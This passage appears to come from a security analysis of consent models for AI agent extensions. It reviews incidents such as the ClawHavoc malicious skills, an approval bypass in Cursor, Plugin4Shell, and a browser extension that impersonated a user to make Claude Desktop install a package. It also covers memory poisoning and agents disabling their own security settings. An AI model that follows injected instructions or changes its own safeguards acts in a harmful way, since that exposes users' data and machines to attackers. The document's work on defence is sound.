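| Administrator allowlist | All 20 if approved | All 20 if approved | All 20 if approved | Anyone the assistant can contact, if approved | Members wait, and may be refused |
| Opt-in, with a separate sandbox and credentials for each tenant | The member who opted in, and users of any shared folder | That member | That member | Anyone that member's assistant can contact | Twenty setups, and no shared memory or chat account |

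"All 20" understates the harm, since the files and logins may also give access to customers' data.

On this server, a malicious extension would expose the same people under individual opt-in as it would if one member decided for everyone. It may need to run only once, so the expected exposure is still the 12.8 people calculated earlier. Individual opt-in does reduce the risk from accidents and prompt injections, because the extension would run only when a member who had enabled it used it, and so fewer hostile tickets would reach it.

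Content saved by an extension can also remain in an agent's memory after a user withdraws consent. If the extension writes a false instruction into the shared memory, the assistant may follow it for a colleague weeks after the engineer has removed the extension. When revoking access, the team would have to check what the extension had saved, which might be difficult without a clean copy of the memory.

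An administrator's allowlist affects how likely an extension is to be installed, but an approved extension has the same access it would have had if it were on by default. On OpenClaw and IronClaw, a user could get the agent to disable security measures by changing its own configuration. If the agent can edit the file that contains the allowlist, a user or an extension might be able to add to it, so the administrator should keep the list somewhere the agent's account can't write.

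Of the designs in the table, only separate sandboxes and credentials make one member's refusal effective. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool that gives each tenant a complete gateway in its own container, with separate files, credentials and chat accounts. The person who runs the host can still read everything, so tenants who don't trust that person need separate machines.

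Even then, OpenClaw's containers can connect to the internet by default, though they can't contact one another directly. A compromised extension could send the member's data to an outsider, or send her colleagues a convincing message from her assistant. Preventing this requires limiting where each container can connect and whom each assistant can message.

Full isolation would also prevent the ticket extension from deleting logs, which are on a server that the whole team uses. Sharing the log folder with a member's container would let the extension work, but a mistake there could then affect everyone. The age-limited deletion tool suggested earlier would be safer.

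The team could keep its shared assistant and run the ticket extension on a second gateway that all twenty members can use. This gateway would run under a different operating-system account, with access only to the ticket system and the log-deletion tool. Because the members trust one another, they do not need a separate gateway each. An attacker might still use a hostile ticket to delete old logs or misuse the ticket system, but could not reach the team's transcripts, memory or other logins.

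## Incidents and disclosed vulnerabilities

In all seven cases below, someone had agreed to an extension, a connection or a browser add-on, and the problem came from something the agreement didn't cover. Opt-in consent prevented none of them, though it usually limited how many people they affected. Attackers caused two, researchers demonstrated four with no reported victims, and Asana discovered one as a bug in its own service.

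| Case | What happened | Decision that failed | Effect of opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | Attackers published hundreds of malicious skills | Adding an extension | Limited it to people who installed one |
| Cursor, July 2025 | Researchers demonstrated a flaw | Enabling an extension | Limited it to people who had approved a server |
| Plugin4Shell, September 2026 | Researchers demonstrated a flaw | Adding an extension | Limited it to people with an affected plugin |
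| Claude Dispatch, November 2026 | A researcher demonstrated a flaw | Approving an action | Little, because an attacker could click "Allow" |
| Asana, June 2025 | A bug put customers' data within reach of other customers | Limiting access | Limited it to customers who had connected |
| Smithery, June 2025 | Researchers demonstrated a flaw | Limiting access | Limited it to users of the hosted servers |
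| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Attackers stole data from hundreds of organisations | Limiting access | Limited it to the accounts customers had connected |

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

At the start of February 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace had 2,857 skills. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all of them with the help of an OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious ones. A researcher at Koi confirmed each finding.

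A single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of the 341 skills. Its skills posed as useful tools, including 111 for cryptocurrency and 57 for YouTube. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. The skills' instructions told users to install another program first. On a Mac, this program was malware that steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. On Windows, it could record keystrokes.

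Users therefore consented to the skill and then ran the malware themselves, outside the agent. Approval prompts and the agent's sandbox apply only to commands the agent tries to run, so neither protected these users. Automated review like Claude Code's would have helped only if users had asked the agent to do the installation.

The remaining six skills used other methods. Two of them could search a prediction market, but a line hidden in their code gave an attacker control of the machine during an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address. An enforced manifest could have stopped the weather tool, which had no legitimate need to read that file, but it would not have stopped malware that users installed by hand.

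By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. This was more than double its earlier count, though the share had fallen from about 12% to 8%. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes all 1,184 to 12 accounts, one of which published 677. These totals mostly reflect how quickly a few accounts could upload skills. They don't show how many people ran the malware, and even a download count wouldn't show who followed the skills' instructions.

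Before the campaign, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPNCentral. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that the marketplace responded by partnering with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Scanning a skill's own files could still miss this kind of attack, because the ClawHavoc skills linked to malware stored elsewhere. The Windows program was also in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open. In July and August, Pandey and colleagues judged about one in twenty skills from ClawHub and another marketplace malicious or suspicious, so the added review had evidently not solved the problem.

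Some of the later malicious skills that Koi found were disguised as security scanners, so a cautious user looking for a way to check other skills could have installed one.

Because skills were opt-in, the malware did not reach OpenClaw users who never chose one of these skills. An administrator's allowlist would probably have reduced the harm further, since few administrators would approve a new skill from an unknown account. Without an allowlist, a single member of the twenty-person team could have exposed everyone by following the instructions on the shared server. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that installing a malicious skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, even without the extra program.

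### An approved server that could change

ClawHavoc skills were already harmful when people agreed to install them, whereas in the code editor Cursor, a user could approve something harmless that later became harmful.

Cursor asked for approval the first time it found an MCP server in a project's configuration file. It then stored the server's name, but not the approved command. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that somebody with write access to a shared project could later change the command, and Cursor would run the new one every time the user opened the project, without asking again.

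The flaw affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In Check Point's tests of the new version, any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

If twenty teammates had used Cursor on the same project and each had read and approved a harmless server, an outsider who stole one member's password could have changed the server's command and run code on all twenty machines. Although each teammate would have checked the server before opting in, their consent would have protected them only until someone edited the command.

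The new prompts still don't protect users of unpinned servers, which can download different code even if no one edits the configuration. Kapner and colleagues found unpinned servers in about a quarter of public setups that used MCP.

### Plugins that didn't match the reviewed version

Pinning is supposed to ensure that an agent installs only the version of a plugin that the marketplace reviewed. The marketplace records that version's commit hash, which identifies the exact code.

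*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, revealed that four coding agents requested a plugin's pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would install it as if it were the reviewed version. AIR calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to do anything at the time of the attack.

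Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives the status of each agent as of 21 September:

| Agent | Patch status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

The fix is a single check after the download that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ. The agent has to perform this check. According to AIR, a marketplace can block one form of the attack by restricting where plugins are stored, but this doesn't help with Gemini CLI.

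The term "zero-click" makes the attack sound easier than it is. The victim must already have chosen the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository. AIR argues that repositories are often easy to take over, citing its own earlier research on 925 hijacked skills. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and advertises that its customers were unaffected, so it benefits if people distrust the alternatives. The patches from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the flaw was real than AIR's own account.

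Because plugins were opt-in, the flaw affected only people who had a plugin whose repository an attacker could control. Reviewing the plugin more carefully would not have helped, because the agent could install something other than what the reviewer had read. An organisation that reviewed a plugin once and installed it for every employee would have been worse off than one where a few people chose it, because a malicious replacement could have reached the whole staff.

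### Renewing consent when code changes

Both flaws suggest that consent should lapse when an extension's code changes. How well this works depends on what the platform compares.

| Approval tied to | What can change without a new approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The extension's name | The command and all the code it runs | Cursor up to version 1.2.4 |
| The startup command | Code that the command downloads | Cursor since version 1.3 |
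| A pinned version that the agent doesn't check | The installed code | The four agents before any fix |
| A pinned version that the agent checks | Packages the extension downloads later, and remote services | Claude Code and Codex after their fixes |

None of these methods works well for a remote MCP server, because its operator can change the code at any time without any visible change on the user's machine. Agreeing to use a remote server is therefore closer to trusting its operator than to approving software.

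Asking again after every change would also produce many requests. If the team had ten extensions and each changed once a month, every member would see 120 requests a year, or 2,400 across the team, mostly for harmless updates. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and a message that an extension has moved from version 2.3 to 2.4 gives people much less information to judge by.

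A platform could request consent only when an update needs more access, as clawpatrol does for a plugin's network connections. This stops an extension from gaining new permissions unnoticed, but a hostile update may not need any. The ticket extension can already delete files, so its next version could delete the wrong ones without new permissions.

An administrator could instead review each update once for the whole team, which would reduce the 2,400 requests to 120. That seems better for an extension with shell access, provided the administrator reads the changes, but security fixes would wait in the same queue as everything else. Automatic updates are probably fine for an extension that only reformats text inside a sandbox.

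### From the browser to another computer

Consent can also go wrong when the code hasn't changed. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which could run commands on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension installed in the web browser, not in the agent, could also use Dispatch.

A browser extension with permission to control the claude.ai website could send instructions to Claude Desktop as though the user had written them. It could also click the "Allow" buttons. Claude Desktop could be running on a different computer, as long as it was signed in to the same Claude account. A malicious extension installed at home could therefore put a work laptop at risif the user was signed in to the same personal account on both.

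Weizman's demonstration used four prepared messages and automated clicks. Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar package, so one of the messages, written as if by the user, offered reassurance, and Claude then installed the package. The package only opened the Calculator, but it could have run more harmful commands with the same access.

In this attack, the user had allowed a browser extension to read and change a website, a broad permission that doesn't normally include running programs. Claude Desktop had much greater rights and treated the web session as proof that requests came from the user, so this is another confused deputy problem. More approval prompts would not have helped, because the extension could answer those as well. Automated review could also fail, since the attacker was writing messages as the user.

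Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October, but on 4 November Weizman described the retirement as still under way. Retiring Dispatch would not fully prevent the attack. According to Weizman, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow it by design, because they also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

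A stronger design would require confirmation somewhere the browser can't reach, such as on the computer that will run the command. That would make the feature much less useful to someone who is away from the computer. Confirming on a phone might be a reasonable middle ground if the request came from a browser, but it wouldn't protect someone whose phone was compromised.

Sharing an assistant would make the problem worse. Suppose a team of twenty controlled its assistant through a website, and each member had an independent 2% chance of having a malicious browser extension that could use the assistant. The chance that at least one member had such an extension would be about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). The assistant might then run an outsider's commands even though the team had carefully checked every extension on the assistant itself.

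### Asana's customers and their colleagues

Customers usually can't inspect how a hosted service separates their data from other customers' data. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that outside AI assistants could use its customers' data. On 4 June, Asana discovered a bug that could have let MCP users see information from other organisations.

Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June and fixed the bug. The security company UpGuard (2025) found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana also reset every connection, as Lyons reported in The Register. Customers had to reconnect manually, which was a form of renewed consent.

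Asana told BleepingComputer that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. This was less than 1% of Asana's more than 130,000 customers. Asana didn't answer The Register when it asked how many were affected.

The opt-in requirement probably explains much of that low figure. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces Asana's status notice, which described the server as a service for "customers who've opted-in". If Asana had connected everyone by default, the same bug could have affected up to 130 times as many customers, though the increase might have been smaller because unused connections might not have exposed anything.

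But each of those customers was an organisation, and most employees had probably not made the decision. According to UpGuard, the bug could expose only what an organisation's MCP user was allowed to see. That would normally include projects shared with colleagues who had never connected an assistant. Asana's *MCP Server* warns that the tool is experimental and may have bugs, but the warning is for the person who enables it. Administrators can block the connection, according to Asana's instructions for a later version. Unless they do, one employee can accept the risk for everyone on a shared project.

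### One token for thousands of servers

Smithery runs MCP servers on behalf of their developers. On 10 June 2025, GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, found that a mistake in Smithery's build system let developers read files outside the submitted project. One of these files contained an access token for the company that supplied Smithery's machines.

The token should have given access only to a store of server images. It also let its holder run commands on the machines, including those running 3,243 applications, most of which were MCP servers. GitGuardian recorded traffic to one server and found a key that a user's software had sent. An attacker could have done the same across the platform and collected the keys of thousands of users.

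Smithery acknowledged the report on 13 June, replaced the token the next day and had a complete fix by 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw, and published its account in October. The figure of 3,243 applications comes from the hosting company's own list, so it is good evidence of how many applications the token could reach, though it isn't a count of victims.

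Opt-in gave users only limited protection. They risked keys only for the servers they had connected, but they could not have seen or refused the excessive rights of Smithery's own token. A narrower token would have contained the mistake without requiring users to decide anything.

GitGuardian also criticises the keys that most of these servers used. They were long-lived, so a thief could keep using them, and they were hard to restrict to particular actions. Short-lived tokens with narrow rights would have reduced the damage, although tokens need protection too, as the theft from Salesloft shows.

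### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is a chatbot, owned by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. Salesloft stored OAuth tokens, which let Drift use a customer's accounts at other services without a password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later into Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens.

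From about 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use for sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers mainly wanted passwords and keys for further attacks. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September with new credentials and tighter access limits.

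Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, wrote that hundreds of organisations were affected.

Cloudflare reported that the attackers first entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and exported the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. It searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers may have pasted into support requests. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious use.

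Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, and that connection gave the attackers access to the support cases of customers who had not chosen Drift themselves. An approval prompt inside Drift could not have helped, because the attackers used the tokens directly. The theft didn't depend on fooling a model, but it is evidence of the danger of standing access, which an agent's extensions often also have.

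The harm depended heavily on the scope of the grant. Attackers also stole tokens for Drift Email, but these could reach only the Google accounts that somebody had specifically connected. The software company Elastic found that only one of its email accounts was exposed. Individual opt-in worked well here because Google enforced the limit on each token. Nothing enforces a comparable limit on the team's single-account server.

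After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The attackers made their main export about four and a half days after they first got in, so had this schedule already been in place, a replacement on a random day of the week would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the two. Even then, it would have stopped the export only if the attackers could not also steal the new token from Drift.

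The ticket extension could create the same risk. If its login can read every ticket, anyone who steals the login can read them all, including any passwords customers have pasted into them. A login limited to the current ticket would expose far less and still let the extension do its job.

### What case reports leave out

The cases above can't show how often opt-in consent works, because on a platform that requires it, an extension that nobody approves never runs and so can't cause an incident. Suppose 100 teams come across a malicious skill and 60 turn it down. Those 60 refusals leave no incident to report, while some of the other 40 teams may appear in the news as examples of consent failing.

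The seven cases don't show that default permission is safer either, even though none involved an extension that a vendor had switched on for everyone. People may report a bundled extension's failure as an ordinary bug in the product. A fair comparison would need similar extensions under both rules and the number of people who used each.

Demonstrations by researchers are good evidence that an attack is possible, particularly when the vendor confirms it or releases a fix, but poor evidence of how often such attacks happen. Researchers also tend to examine popular products, so Claude's repeated appearance in these cases doesn't mean it is less secure than untested products. Koi, AIR and Forever Security, where Weizman published, all used their reports to promote security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the worst outcome.

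Real attacks can go unnoticed. The thieves who copied Cloudflare's data deleted the record of the export job, so Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from other logs. Nobody told Elastic that the Drift theft had affected it, and it found the exposed account only because it investigated on its own. A smaller company without a security team might not have discovered the exposure.

Marketplaces could fill part of this gap. ClawHub could publish how many people viewed and installed each malicious skill before it was removed. The difference would give a rough idea of how many people avoided the skill, though some of them would have left because they wanted a different tool, not because they recognised the danger.
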